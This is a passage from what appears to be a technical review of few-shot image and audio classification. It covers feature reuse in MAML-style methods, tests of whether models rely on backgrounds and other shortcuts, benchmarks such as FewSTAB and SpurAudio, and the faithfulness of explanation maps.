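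A model can also be trained to change its features during adaptation instead of reusing them. In 2021, Oh, Yoo and colleagues proposed BOIL (Body Only update in Inner Loop), which reverses ANIL by freezing the head during adaptation and changing the body. The score for class $k$ on a picture $x$ is $w_k^\top f(x)$, where $w_k$ is the head's list of weights for that class. Because $w_k$ is frozen, the model can raise this score for its support pictures only by changing their embeddings $f(x)$. BOIL was more accurate than MAML, particularly when the test tasks used a different kind of picture from the training tasks.

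A BOIL model would fail the freezing test completely, because freezing its body leaves nothing to adapt. Where a model stores task knowledge depends on how it was trained, so the result for MAML should not be applied to other methods without repeating the check.

### What kind of features training leaves behind

If tasks mostly reuse the shared features, the next thing to establish is how those features differ from the ones an ordinary classifier learns. Goldblum and colleagues, whose meta-learned networks grouped classes more tightly than conventionally trained ones, compared the spread within classes with the spread between them. With $C$ classes and $N$ pictures per class, their measure is

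$$R_{FC} = \frac{C}{N}\,\frac{\sum_{i,j}\|f(x_{i,j})-\mu_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|\mu_i-\mu\|^2},$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is picture $j$ of class $i$, $\mu_i$ is the average embedding of that class, and $\mu$ is the average of all the embeddings. A low value means compact, well-separated classes.

MetaOptNet and R2-D2 both keep the body fixed during adaptation, and on miniImageNet both had more compact classes, shown by a lower measure, after meta-learning than after conventional training. The measure was 1.29 instead of 3.13 for MetaOptNet, and 2.60 instead of 3.58 for R2-D2. MAML's classes were less compact than those of a conventionally trained network of the same design, with a measure of 3.94 for the 1-shot model and 3.35 for the conventional network.

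ProtoNet, MetaOptNet and MAML all reuse features, because adaptation changes the body of the network little or not at all. But training arranges those features differently in each, so we learn little about the features themselves from knowing that a model reuses them.

To test whether compact classes cause better few-shot accuracy, Goldblum and colleagues added $R_{FC}$ as a penalty to conventional training. On 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, this raised the accuracy of the MetaOptNet design from 56.18% to 59.38%, about half the way to the meta-learned network's 62.64%. It also raised the CKA between the conventional and meta-learned networks from 0.70 to 0.82. Compactness thus accounts for a good part of the advantage on these tasks, though the penalty may also have changed other things.

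They also proved that one-shot accuracy between two classes approaches 100% as the classes become more compact. If $\epsilon$ is the sum of the two classes' variances divided by the variance of both classes pooled, the chance of a correct answer is at least $1-32\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$ for small $\epsilon$. This bound is very loose, since it exceeds the 50% expected from guessing only when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.015. It explains why compactness should help but cannot predict the accuracy of a real network.

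Meta-learned features did not always perform better, either. With five examples per class on CIFAR-FS, the conventionally trained R2-D2 network scored 82.8% and the meta-learned one 79.4%.

Huisman (2024), in *Understanding deep meta-learning*, investigated why conventional training sometimes outperforms meta-learning. He compared three ways of training a network: conventional training followed by finetuning the last layer, a version of MAML that saves computation by leaving out second derivatives, and Reptile. Reptile trains briefly on one task, moves the shared starting weights part of the way towards the result, and repeats this on the next task.

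Huisman first used a toy problem with a single weight and two tasks. The best value of the weight was 5 for the first task and 100 for the second. The loss for the second task was almost flat below 50, so a model starting there would learn that task slowly. Conventional training settled near the first task's best value and could not learn the second task. Given 25 adaptation steps, MAML settled at about 85, a bad value for the first task but one from which the model could reach either task's best value. Starting weights chosen this way are hard to interpret because they represent a convenient starting point for adaptation.

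He then froze each image network's body and trained a new last layer to tell all the test classes apart, using 60% of the pictures for training and the rest for testing. This is a probe like those in the previous section, but it predicts classes instead of backgrounds. The conventionally trained features did best in every setting, and MAML's features became less informative as the networks got deeper.

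However, networks with better probe results did not reliably have better few-shot accuracy. On miniImageNet the correlation was 0.82 for finetuning and −0.77 for MAML, so MAML networks tended to learn new tasks better when their features separated the classes less well. Each correlation comes from 15 runs across three network sizes, and Huisman advises great caution in interpreting them. They are still a reason not to choose between few-shot models by their probe results.

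He also found that replacing the head's starting weights with random ones before adaptation lowered the accuracy of MAML and Reptile, and that hundreds of extra steps did not close the gap. Raghu and colleagues could discard the head only because they replaced gradient steps with a direct comparison of embeddings. If adaptation starts from the head's learned weights, the head also holds knowledge shared across tasks, and an inspection should include it.

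These experiments used small networks and benchmarks from the late 2010s, so their exact accuracies have little bearing on current systems. Their methods still apply to any model that adapts by changing its weights.

### Starting weights and architecture as sources of bias

People often infer a network's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution it tends to learn, from its architecture. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filters all over an image, which should suit it to pictures. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested how far such expectations hold once meta-learning has chosen the starting weights. They meta-trained 430 models of four types: multilayer perceptrons (which have no built-in assumptions about images), convolutional networks, LSTMs (which read their input as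 a sequence) and transformers. They used a variant of MAML that also learns the size and direction of the adaptation step.

In one task, the models learned a rule such as "red and large" from ten labelled pictures of simple shapes. In another, they learned to distinguish 20 Omniglot characters using five examples of each. Bencomo and colleagues compared the results with those of the same architectures trained on each task from random weights.

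| Architecture | Concept task, random start | Concept task, meta-learned start | Omniglot, random start | Omniglot, meta-learned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 77.5% | 93.5% | 28.5% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 84.2% | 93.7% | 73.6% | 94.9% |
| LSTM | 81.8% | 94.6% | 8.3% | 26.0% |
| Transformer | 80.7% | 94.3% | 11.9% | 89.6% |

*The random-start figures are for 200 training steps on the new task.*

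On the concept task, meta-learning almost eliminated the differences between architectures. On Omniglot, it raised the transformer from near the bottom to within about five points of the convolutional network, but the LSTM stayed far behind. Architecture mattered again when the training tasks were less varied. After meta-training only on ancient alphabets, the convolutional network still scored 89.8% on the test alphabets, while the transformer fell to 55.4%.

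A third task shows how strongly the starting weights can bias a model. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained models to learn remainder functions, such as the remainder after division by 7, from noisy examples. They used divisors up to 20 for meta-training and divisors from 21 to 40 for testing. For every architecture, the average squared error was below 0.3 on familiar divisors and above 50 on new ones, even when the support set covered every number in the range.

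With that much support data, every architecture did better from random weights after a single training step than from its meta-learned weights. The meta-learned starting weights easily outweighed the support set. For example, an LSTM given 20 support points produced curves that resembled the divisors it had trained on, even though the points clearly fit a different pattern.

Whether a few-shot model is a transformer or a convolutional network therefore reveals little about its biases on tasks like those it trained on. The training tasks are more informative. But Bencomo and colleagues measured only accuracy and error, so two architectures with the same score may still rely on different features.

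### Whether the new classes were really new

Feature reuse might simply occur because the models had already learned the test classes. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego examined a version of this possibility in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (2026). They tested ProtoNets and two related models on eight datasets of photographs, handwriting, music notation and medical scans. They trained each model either on other classes from the test dataset, on a different dataset, or on only the support set.

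In every case the test classes were absent from the earlier training, so their results do not show that the models had already learned those classes. But the models had been trained on similar images. All Omniglot characters are black-and-white handwriting, and miniImageNet contains closely related classes such as the house finch and the robin.

On average, earlier training on the same dataset added 33.41 percentage points over no earlier training, and earlier training on a different dataset added 23.75. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues regard the 9.66-point difference as an optimistic bias in the usual benchmarks. The difference was only 2 to 3 points for miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, the source of most of the evidence on feature reuse.

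The average also mixes suitable sources with very unsuitable ones. On 20-way 5-shot Omniglot tasks, a model trained on other Omniglot characters scored 61.7%, while models trained on other datasets scored between 45.5% and 72.6%. At least one other dataset prepared a model better than Omniglot did, so the gap cannot reflect familiarity alone.

The most relevant result for the freezing test comes from also training the model's shared weights on the support set. This raised accuracy by an average of 1.37 points when the model had first been trained on the same dataset, and by 7.69 points when it had been trained on a different one. With a single example per class, it lowered accuracy slightly in the same-dataset case and raised it by 3.80 points in the different-dataset case. Reusing features unchanged works well when the new pictures resemble the old ones, but less well otherwise.

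Galan-Cuenca and colleagues did not test MAML, and their models adapted for thousands of steps instead of a handful. Still, the results are consistent with BOIL's advantage on unfamiliar pictures, and Raghu and colleagues noted that their own study was mainly about benchmark datasets. Someone who adapts a network trained on photographs to medical scans should repeat the layer-freezing test on scans.

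### From a stable layer to a feature

If the body passes the freezing test, the practitioner can limit the search for an unwanted reliance to the shared weights and the head. If it fails, they have to examine the adapted network separately for each task. Neither result identifies the feature the model relies on. A body can be equally stable whether it represents birds or water, and the model will reuse either representation.

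A similarity score close to 1 does not guarantee unchanged behaviour either. Suppose adaptation slightly alters the embedding network in the two-number example, so that it multiplies the background by 0.32 instead of 0.35. On the same four pictures, CCA between the two versions is 1 and CKA is 0.996. But the factor has fallen below the threshold of one third, so the model's answer for an A object on B's background changes from B to A. RSA does drop, to 0.50, because the two distances that decide the answer swap order and RSA ranks only six distances here. In a realistic test with thousands of distances, one such swap would barely affect the score.

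It is just as easy to read too much into high scores between different networks. Raghu and colleagues found an average CKA of 0.83 between separately trained MAML networks, and 0.72 between a MAML network and one with random weights. Changing the background is still the way to find out whether the model uses it.

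## Testing for reliance on backgrounds and other shortcuts

Changing the background of one waterbird image from a lake to a forest shows whether a single prediction depends on the background. But practitioners usually need to know how much accuracy a few-shot model would lose, over many tasks, if backgrounds were no longer correlated with classes. Because the model learns each task from its support set, the test has to control the backgrounds in both the support and query images.

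### Building matched and mismatched episodes

The test goes as follows.

1. Name an attribute that the model might use, such as the background.
2. Draw the classes for an episode and give each its own background in the support set, such as waterbirds on water and landbirds in a forest.
3. Adapt the model to this support set and measure its accuracy on matched queries, which keep the same pairing.
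4. Measure the accuracy of the same adapted model on mismatched queries, which show each class on another class's background.
5. Measure it again on clean queries, which show the object without its background.
6. Repeat with new classes and support sets, and average each of the three scores over all the episodes.

The main result is the gap between the first two scores:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{matched}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{mismatched}}.$$

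All three kinds of query should use the same support set, since changing the support pictures can shift accuracy by tens of points. The test also needs enough episodes to detect small gaps. If accuracy varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average has a standard error of 1.4 points over 50 episodes and 0.3 points over 1,000. With only 50 episodes, a gap of two points could easily be noise.

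How to get mismatched pictures depends on why the attribute goes with the class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise when people collect the data. Waterbirds spend more time on water, but some stand on land, and a tester can find photographs of those with enough searching. If every waterbird picture in a dataset happens to carry a photographer's signature, the dataset has no exceptions, so the tester has to edit the pictures or collect new ones from another source.

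### Why the test needs clean queries

A gap does not prove that the model uses the background. Photographs of waterbirds on land might show unusual species, or birds half hidden by grass, and a model that ignored backgrounds would still misclassify them more often. Clean queries measure the model's accuracy with the object alone. The scores below are invented to illustrate how to read the common patterns.

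| Matched | Clean | Mismatched | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 89% | The model hardly uses this background |
| 90% | 89% | 60% | The object is enough by itself, but a misleading background overrides it |
| 90% | 62% | 60% | The matching background supplied many of the correct answers |
| 60% | 61% | 59% | The task is hard for other reasons |

The third pattern is ambiguous if all the clean queries come from the mismatched photographs, because those birds may be hard to recognise. It is best to make clean queries by cutting the birds out of both groups of photographs. Any difference between the two clean scores then comes from the birds, and the tester can allow for it when interpreting the gap.

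Clean queries can't replace mismatched ones. In the two-number example, both models classify an A object correctly when its background number is zero, but one of them fails when the background is B's. A clean picture may also be unfamiliar to the model, since a bird on plain grey resembles nothing in the support set. A neutral background that belongs to none of the classes, such as a car park, reduces this problem.

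The model's wrong answers also help show whether it relies on the background. In a 5-way task, errors unrelated to the background should be spread over the four other classes according to how much each resembles the right one. If most of the errors are instead for the class whose background was used in the query, the background is a much more likely cause.

### Finding mismatched pictures with a captioning model

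To find mismatched pictures, Zheng and colleagues' FewSTAB system runs a captioning model on every test picture and extracts the nouns and adjectives from the captions as attributes. This produced 1,111 different attributes for miniImageNet's 20 test classes.

FewSTAB treats an attribute as spurious for a class if at least one picture of the class has it and at least one does not. This rule is easy to automate but only approximates what people mean by a shortcut. For a class of birds, it counts "wing" as spurious if the wings are visible in some pictures and hidden in others. It also misses any shortcut that appears in every picture of the class, such as a signature, even though a model could rely on it completely.

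To build a support set, FewSTAB draws classes at random and picks one spurious attribute for each. It then selects pictures that have their own class's attribute and none of those chosen for the other classes. The queries are pictures that lack their own class's attribute but have another class's. FewSTAB gives priority to queries with few other common attributes, so that a model has fewer other shortcuts to use.

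Zheng and colleagues score each model by its worst-class accuracy. If $\mathrm{acc}_k(T)$ is the share of class $k$'s queries that the model gets right in episode $T$, then over $M$ episodes

$$\text{worst-class accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{T=1}^{M}\min_k \mathrm{acc}_k(T).$$

Average accuracy can hide a shortcut that sharply lowers accuracy on one class but doesn't affect the others. Worst-class accuracy can expose it, but the lowest of several noisy scores is low even when nothing is wrong. With five equally easy classes, 15 queries per class and a 70% chance of getting each query right, worst-class accuracy averages only about 56%. It is therefore meaningful only when compared with worst-class accuracy on ordinary episodes.

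Zheng and colleagues made this comparison for ten few-shot methods. On 5-way 5-shot tasks, ProtoNet's worst-class accuracy on miniImageNet fell from 51.95% on random episodes to 32.07% on FewSTAB's episodes. It fell from 62.53% to 30.95% on tieredImageNet, a larger collection of everyday photographs, and from 75.68% to 60.06% on a dataset of bird species. BOIL's worst-class accuracy on miniImageNet fell only about two points, from 15.21% to 13.09%, but it was already very low on random episodes.

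FewSTAB has no clean queries, but two additional experiments by Zheng and colleagues partly make up for this. In one, they varied how they chose the queries. On miniImageNet, queries that merely lacked their own class's attribute lowered worst-class accuracy by an average of 5.13 points compared with random episodes. When the queries also had another class's attribute, the drop was 13.30 points. Adding the misleading attribute thus lowered accuracy more than removing the helpful one, as one would expect of models that rely on shortcuts.

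In the other experiment, they kept FewSTAB's queries but drew the support pictures at random, so the shortcut was no longer planted in the support set. ANIL's worst-class accuracy still fell by 5.68 points on miniImageNet, compared with 10.54 for the full method, and by 11.05 points on tieredImageNet, compared with 16.88. More than half of the drop therefore remained without the planted shortcut. Some of this could still be shortcut use, because attributes that are common in a class will often appear in a random support set too. The rest probably comes from queries that are hard to classify anyway. FewSTAB's full drop is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of the damage done by the attributes it plants.

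The new episodes also barely changed the ranking of the methods. The rank correlation between worst-class accuracy on random episodes and on FewSTAB's episodes was between 0.90 and 1.00, so someone choosing among these ten methods would have made much the same choice without FewSTAB. FewSTAB is more useful for estimating how far a chosen model's accuracy could fall.

A second captioning model gave almost the same ranking, with correlations of 0.98 or more, even though the two models often disagreed about what was in a picture. On the bird dataset, the first model's attributes were right 70.12% of the time when the second model's were treated as the truth, and 59.28% the other way round. Captioning mistakes affect a ranking less because every method is tested on the same flawed episodes. This doesn't help a practitioner testing one model for one attribute, who should look through the selected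 pictures.

### Collecting pictures with labelled backgrounds

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected new pictures for *MetaCoCo* by searching the web for combinations such as "dog on grass". They spent about 2,500 hours removing unsuitable results, keeping only pictures that two annotators agreed on. The dataset has 175,637 pictures of 100 classes in 155 labelled contexts. A context can be a place, such as grass or rock, or a season, such as autumn.

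On MetaCoCo's 5-way 5-shot tasks, ProtoNet scored 59.50% and MAML 54.21%, both using ResNet12, a medium-sized network. The best method tested reached 72.36%. Zhang and colleagues note that accuracy was lower than on existing benchmarks and conclude that the methods handle misleading contexts poorly. This comparison is weak evidence because the datasets contain different classes and images, so MetaCoCo could be harder for many reasons.

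The comparison within the dataset is more convincing. Models did better when support and query pictures came from the same contexts than when the contexts differed. This is a version of the matched and mismatched test that uses real photographs and human labels. However, it lacks clean queries, and a dog in snow may differ from a dog on grass in pose, size in the picture and lighting as well as background.

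### Mixing sounds to control the background exactly

Sound avoids most of these problems. Two recordings played together add up, so an experimenter can put any background behind any sound and also present the same sound without it. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) used this to run the most complete version of the test described here so far.

They took recordings from five public datasets and chose 38 sounds for the models to recognise, such as coughs, chainsaws and pigs. They paired each sound with four unrelated backgrounds. Pigs, for example, appear with church bells, an idling engine, rain or a siren. They reserved eight sounds for the test tasks but used the same backgrounds in training and testing, so a model may have been trained on many clips of other sounds with rain before it is tested on pigs with rain.

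The mixing formula for a foreground sound $x_{\text{fg}}$ and a background $x_{\text{bg}}$ is

$$x_{\text{mix}} = x_{\text{fg}} + \alpha\,10^{(L_{\text{fg}}-L_{\text{bg}}-8)/20}\,x_{\text{bg}},$$

where $L$ is the loudness of each recording in decibels. With $\alpha = 1$, the background ends up 8 decibels quieter than the foreground, a typical difference in noisy everyday settings. If the original background recording is 5 decibels louder than the foreground, for instance, the exponent is $-13/20$ and the formula reduces the background to about 22% of its original amplitude. Raising $\alpha$ makes the background louder.

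Automatic mixing can go wrong, for example, when a recording of traffic noise already contains a siren. Two annotators therefore rated the mixtures for clarity, and only 16,378 of the original 50,116 passed.

In matched episodes, support and query recordings of a class have the same background pairings. In mismatched episodes, the pairings change, and a query's background may also be paired with another class. Abu Ayoub and colleagues tested on 1,000 five-way tasks, each with one or five support recordings and ten queries per class. However, only 56 sets of five classes can be drawn from the eight test sounds. Running more episodes makes the averages for these sounds more precise, but gives little evidence of how a model would do on others.

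### What happened when the backgrounds changed

The main experiments cover more than 20 few-shot methods. The table gives 5-shot results for some of them with Conv64, a small network of four convolutional layers. Baseline and Baseline++ train the network conventionally and then fit a new last layer to the support set. Baseline compares embeddings by their dot product, which depends on their length and direction, while Baseline++ uses cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. DN4 compares many small parts of each recording instead of one overall embedding.

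| Method | Matched | Mismatched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.79% | 63.14% | 12.65 |
| ProtoNet | 71.94% | 61.17% | 10.77 |
| DN4 | 80.58% | 72.64% | 7.94 |
| Baseline++ | 65.20% | 59.23% | 5.97 |
| R2D2 | 72.64% | 67.19% | 5.45 |
| ANIL | 65.15% | 59.75% | 5.40 |
| BOIL | 65.59% | 60.36% | 5.23 |
| MAML | 69.11% | 64.87% | 4.24 |

The gap alone is a poor basis for choosing a method. Baseline++ has less than half of Baseline's gap, mainly because it is much less accurate when the backgrounds match. It is also less accurate on mismatched queries. DN4 has a larger gap than MAML but is almost eight points more accurate on mismatched queries. A user who expects backgrounds to change should look at mismatched accuracy first.

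With one support recording per class, the gaps were much smaller. ProtoNet fell by 2.30 points, from 52.13% to 49.83%, and MAML scored slightly higher on mismatched queries than on matched ones. Abu Ayoub and colleagues conclude that every method suffers a gap at every number of examples, which is not true of a few methods in the 1-shot setting.

Moving from one example per class to five raised ProtoNet's accuracy by 19.81 points on matched queries, where the shortcut still worked, and by 11.34 points on mismatched ones. The gain was probably larger on matched queries because averaging five recordings removes what is peculiar to any one cough, while a background shared by all five stays in the prototype. When Abu Ayoub and colleagues tried up to ten examples per class with three of the methods, the gap between matched and mismatched accuracy widened at first and then levelled off.

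They also made the shortcut more misleading in one set of episodes, where the test sounds shared nearly all their backgrounds, such as rain, car horns and a crying baby. Backgrounds from one class's support recordings therefore appeared in other classes' queries, and accuracy fell further than in the standard mismatched episodes. The gap between matched and mismatched queries also grew when they made the background louder. A louder background makes sounds harder to recognise in both kinds of query, so masking alone should not widen the gap.

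Accuracy on clean queries was between the other two. If the background only made the sounds harder to hear, removing it should have raised accuracy at least to the matched level. It did not, so some of the correct answers on matched queries probably depended on the background.

Part of the shortfall may instead come from a mismatch between the clean queries and the support recordings, which were all mixed. Clean recordings produced longer embeddings than mixed ones, with an average length of 83.26 compared with 58.69 in the ProtoNet, so the clean queries differed from the support set even when the foreground was the same. A neutral background that is new to every class in the episode would have been a useful additional control.

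### How the decision rule changes the gap

A larger network might separate a sound from its background more easily. To test this, Abu Ayoub and colleagues took large networks that other groups had trained on audio, froze them, and applied different few-shot decision rules to their embeddings. With the network fixed, any difference in results comes from the decision rule.

Six of the eight networks were far more accurate than Conv64, partly because the training data of several of them already covered the test sounds, but the gaps between matched and mismatched queries remained. With Qwen2-Audio-7B, a seven-billion-parameter audio language model, ProtoNet's rule scored 94.72% on matched queries and 84.99% on mismatched ones, so errors were almost three times as common on mismatched queries. The gap of 9.73 points is close to the 10.77 for Conv64.

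One rule, Proto-LP, did much better, scoring 98.22% and 96.73%, a loss of only 1.49 points. It is transductive, meaning it considers all the queries of a task together instead of one at a time. It links similar queries and spreads labels along the links. A cough with an unfamiliar background may still get the right label, even if it is far from the cough prototype, because it is close to other coughs.

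The advantage depends on the network, as these 5-shot results show.

| Frozen network | ProtoNet accuracy, matched | ProtoNet gap | Baseline gap | Baseline++ gap | Proto-LP gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 95.88% | 8.46 | 7.64 | 9.14 | 2.56 |
| CLAP | 95.30% | 8.32 | 8.47 | 8.71 | 1.75 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 94.72% | 9.73 | 9.35 | 10.39 | 1.49 |
| HTSAT-CLAP | 93.36% | 8.69 | 8.39 | 9.31 | 3.45 |
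| AudioMAE | 93.05% | 13.03 | 12.15 | 12.24 | 2.40 |
| BEATs | 89.28% | 12.33 | 11.54 | 12.67 | 6.76 |
| PaSST | 61.07% | 5.31 | 3.58 | 5.72 | 5.72 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | 50.79% | 11.64 | 10.40 | 12.90 | 11.14 |

Proto-LP helped most with networks that already separated the classes well, and its advantage disappeared with PaSST and Wav2Vec 2.0. This fits Abu Ayoub and colleagues' view that transductive rules need the queries to form distinct clusters. When they don't, a query's neighbours often belong to other classes and pass on the wrong label. With Conv64, Proto-LP had a gap of only 2.01 points, but it scored 54.56% on mismatched queries, compared with ProtoNet's 61.17%.

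Considering all the queries together is not enough by itself either. BPA, another transductive method, lost 12.30 points with Qwen2-Audio-7B, more than ProtoNet did.

Proto-LP also had favourable conditions, since each task supplied 50 queries, ten from every class. A user with a single recording to classify has no other queries to link it to. A small gap does not prove that the rule ignores backgrounds, either. Queries of the same class may cluster partly because they share a background, even one that differs from the support set's. Giving every query of a class a different background would show whether this happens.

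### Do the proposed explanations hold up?

Abu Ayoub and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the gaps. In all 15 Conv64 models they examined, adding a background shortened the embeddings but barely changed their direction. In the ProtoNet, the average cosine similarity to the clean prototype of the correct class was 0.938 for clean sounds and 0.928 for mixed ones. They conclude that the background mainly affects an embedding's length, so rules that ignore length should resist the shortcut.

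Length can matter to a ProtoNet. For a query embedding $q$ at an angle $\theta_k$ to the prototype $p_k$ of class $k$, the squared distance is

$$\|q-p_k\|^2 = \|q\|^2 + \|p_k\|^2 - 2\|q\|\|p_k\|\cos\theta_k.$$

The first term is the same for every class, so shortening the query changes the answer only if the prototypes differ in length. Suppose the prototypes are $(4,0)$ and $(1,1)$. A query at $(3,1)$ has squared distances of 2 and 4, so it belongs to the first class. Halving its length moves it to $(1.5, 0.5)$, where the squared distances are 6.5 and 0.5, so it now belongs to the second class. Under cosine similarity, it belongs to the first class at both lengths.

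However, Abu Ayoub and colleagues measured the shortening between clean and mixed sounds, and both matched and mismatched episodes consist entirely of mixed sounds. The shortening could explain the gap only if different backgrounds shortened the embeddings by different amounts. The small change in direction is also hard to judge without knowing how far apart the classes are. A drop of 0.01 in cosine similarity is trivial if the next-closest class has a similarity of 0.5, but could be enough to change the answer if that class is at 0.92.

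The accuracy results contradict the simple version of the explanation. Unlike Baseline, Baseline++ uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, yet it had the larger gap on all eight frozen networks. The difference between the two methods was only 0.24 points on CLAP (8.71 versus 8.47) but 2.5 points on Wav2Vec 2.0. Cosine similarity had a clear benefit only with Conv64, where the two methods also trained their networks differently. With ResNet12, the gap was 11.21 points for Baseline++ and 10.84 for Baseline.

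Abu Ayoub and colleagues partly recognise this, saying that in deeper networks the background also affects direction. But they still list cosine similarity among the rules that shrink the gap by an order of magnitude in large networks, and their results do not support this claim. Even Proto-LP's gaps on the four networks they highlight were only roughly three to seven times smaller than ProtoNet's.

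Their other explanation is that methods that update the body while learning a task, such as MAML and BOIL, can suppress background features, whereas ANIL and R2D2 keep whatever shortcuts are in the frozen body. On Conv64 the gaps were 4.24 points for MAML, 5.23 for BOIL and 5.40 for ANIL. The largest difference, between MAML and ANIL, is 1.16 points, and each result is an average over only three training runs. If the runs are independent, the reported spread gives this difference a standard error of about 1.2 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

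R2D2 also complicates the argument, because its body stays fixed during adaptation, yet it scored 67.19% on mismatched queries, above MAML's 64.87%. This is less surprising given Raghu and colleagues' finding that adapting the body of a MAML network contributes little. A better test would be to adapt one trained MAML model with and without a frozen body and compare the two gaps.

The evidence for comparing small parts of a recording, as DN4 does, is stronger, at least when the network has been trained for it. With ResNet18, a deeper network, DN4 fell from 84.12% to 80.66%, while ProtoNet fell from 77.10% to 64.89%. DN4 may have fallen less because it can match the parts where the cough is prominent, while ProtoNet averages the whole recording into one embedding. But DN4 had no consistent advantage on the frozen networks, and with BEATs it lost more than ProtoNet did (21.48 points compared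 with 12.33).

Practitioners can't yet predict from a method's design how much it will rely on backgrounds. The same method can do well with one network and badly with another, so the test has to use the exact combination of method and network that will be deployed.

### Shortcuts that the test can miss

A small gap rules out reliance only on the attribute that the tester changed. FewSTAB extends the search to every attribute its captioning model mentions, but captions rarely describe camera noise, image compression or the faint marks that a particular scanner leaves. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes medical models that relied on hospital identifiers when diagnosing pneumonia.

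The same problem can occur in a carefully built benchmark. SpurAudio combines recordings from five datasets, which may differ in their microphones and rooms. If most coughs came from one dataset and most chainsaws from another, a model could tell them apart by recording quality. Changing the background would not reveal this, because the quality of the foreground recording stays the same in matched, mismatched and clean queries. A tester could check for it by taking each class's support recordings from one dataset and its queries from another.

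One shortcut can also hide another. For example, a model might decide by majority vote among the object, its background and its colour, which all agree in the support set. If the tester changes only the background or only the colour, the other two cues outvote it and accuracy stays at 100%. If the tester changes both to match the same wrong class, they outvote the object and the model fails every time.

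Testing attributes in combination would detect this, but the number of conditions grows quickly. If each attribute can be matched or mismatched, two attributes give four combinations and ten give 1,024. FewSTAB partly addresses the problem with little extra work by favoring queries with few other common attributes, which raised the average drop on miniImageNet from 13.30 to 15.05 points. For a particular application, it is probably more useful to list the two or three attributes most likely to change together after deployment, such as the room and the microphone, and change them together in the test.

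## Explaining a single prediction

When a model classifies a photograph of a heron as a landbird, a user needs an explanation of that particular prediction, which average accuracies on matched and mismatched episodes do not provide. The explanation should be faithful, meaning that it identifies what drove the prediction. An explanation can look convincing without being faithful. If a map highlights the heron's beak, someone who knows birds will tend to believe it whether or not the model used the beak.

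A ProtoNet's distances explain its answer exactly, but only in terms of 1,600 unlabelled numbers. To give users something easier to judge, researchers have marked the image regions that matched, decoded prototypes into pictures, or built the prediction from named concepts.

### Marking the regions that matched

*Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (De Marinis, Kaymak and colleagues, 2025) explains models that decide whether each pixel of a query image belongs to a class. Each support image comes with a mask that outlines the object. The model scores how well each position in the query matches each position in the support images, and a later stage turns these scores into a predicted region.

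Their method, Affinity Explainer (AffEx), turns the matching scores into a map.

1. The user picks a region $R$ of the query to explain, usually the predicted object.
2. For each query position $u$, a softmax turns its scores with all support positions $s$ into shares $p_u(s)$.
3. AffEx divides each share by the total that the support position receives from the whole query, and averages the results over the region:

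$$a_R(s) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{u\in R}\frac{p_u(s)}{\sum_{u'}p_{u'}(s)}.$$

4. If the model matches images at several layers, AffEx repeats this for each layer, rescales the maps to the same total and averages them.
5. Positions inside the support mask get a positive sign, and positions outside it a negative one.

The division in step 3 keeps the map from being dominated by support positions that match everything. Suppose a query has one position inside the region and one outside it. The inside position gives three support positions attention shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the outside position gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. After the division, their values for the region are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25. The second support position now ranks first because most of the attention it receives comes from the region.

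The user sees a heat map over each support image. Since all the support images share one softmax, the maps also show which image contributed most. Earlier researchers usually drew such maps on the query instead, to show where it matched the support images.

The maps don't reduce the model's accuracy, because AffEx only uses scores that the model computes anyway. On the DCAMA model, a one-shot prediction took 44 milliseconds and the explanation took 182 milliseconds. Integrated Gradients, a standard method that needs many passes through the network, took about 2.6 seconds.

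### Testing whether the maps are faithful

To test a map, De Marinis and colleagues keep the support pixels it ranks highest, set the others to zero and run the model again. They measure the quality of the prediction by mIoU, the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. If $\mathrm{IC}(p)$ is the mIoU with only the top fraction $p$ of support pixels, then

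$$\mathrm{mIoULoss@}p = \mathrm{IC}(1) - \mathrm{IC}(p).$$

A low loss means the map found pixels that are nearly sufficient by themselves. The table gives the loss, in percentage points, when the model keeps only 1% of the support pixels in 5-shot tasks on Pascal, a collection of everyday photographs.

| Source of the map | DCAMA | SANSA | GF-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 55.24 | 74.26 | 36.19 |
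| Support mask plus slight noise | 35.65 | 66.37 | 10.97 |
| LIME (hides patches and fits a simple model) | 33.81 | 68.23 | 62.70 |
| XRAI (uses gradients and image regions) | 26.25 | 23.00 | Not applicable |
| AffEx | 11.56 | 16.21 | 28.17 |

The noisy mask is an important baseline because it contains only the outline of the object and no information about the model. On DCAMA, five of the seven standard methods did worse than the mask. A map that highlights the object may therefore look sensible and still be less informative than the outline the user drew.

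The noisy mask also beat AffEx on GF-SAM. GF-SAM uses the matching scores only to place a few points on the query, and a separate decoder then segments whole objects around them. To check that the decoder was responsible, De Marinis and colleagues lowered the strongest half of the matching scores inside the mask at every query position. DCAMA lost 58% of its mIoU and INSID3, another model that relies on matching, lost 83%. GF-SAM lost 31%, and Matcher, which has a similar decoder, lost 24%. The two groups differed clearly only after this large change. When they lowered just the top tenth of the scores, Matcher lost more than DCAMA.

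Maps can help diagnose errors. In one query, DCAMA correctly found an elephant but also labelled several zebras as elephant. The map for the whole prediction highlighted the face and back of the support elephant, whereas the map for the true elephant region highlighted only its back. The query elephant's face was hidden. When De Marinis and colleagues restricted the support mask to the back, the model still found the elephant and labelled less of the zebras as elephant. This confirmed, at least for this query, that the support elephant's face contributed to the error, as the maps had suggested.

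### What a map leaves out

A highlighted region shows where the match occurred but not which property matched. *Interpretable Few-shot Learning with Online Attribute Selection* (Zarei and Komeili, 2022) gives the example of a heat map on a bird's head, which could reflect the shape or colour of the beak, or the colour of the eye.

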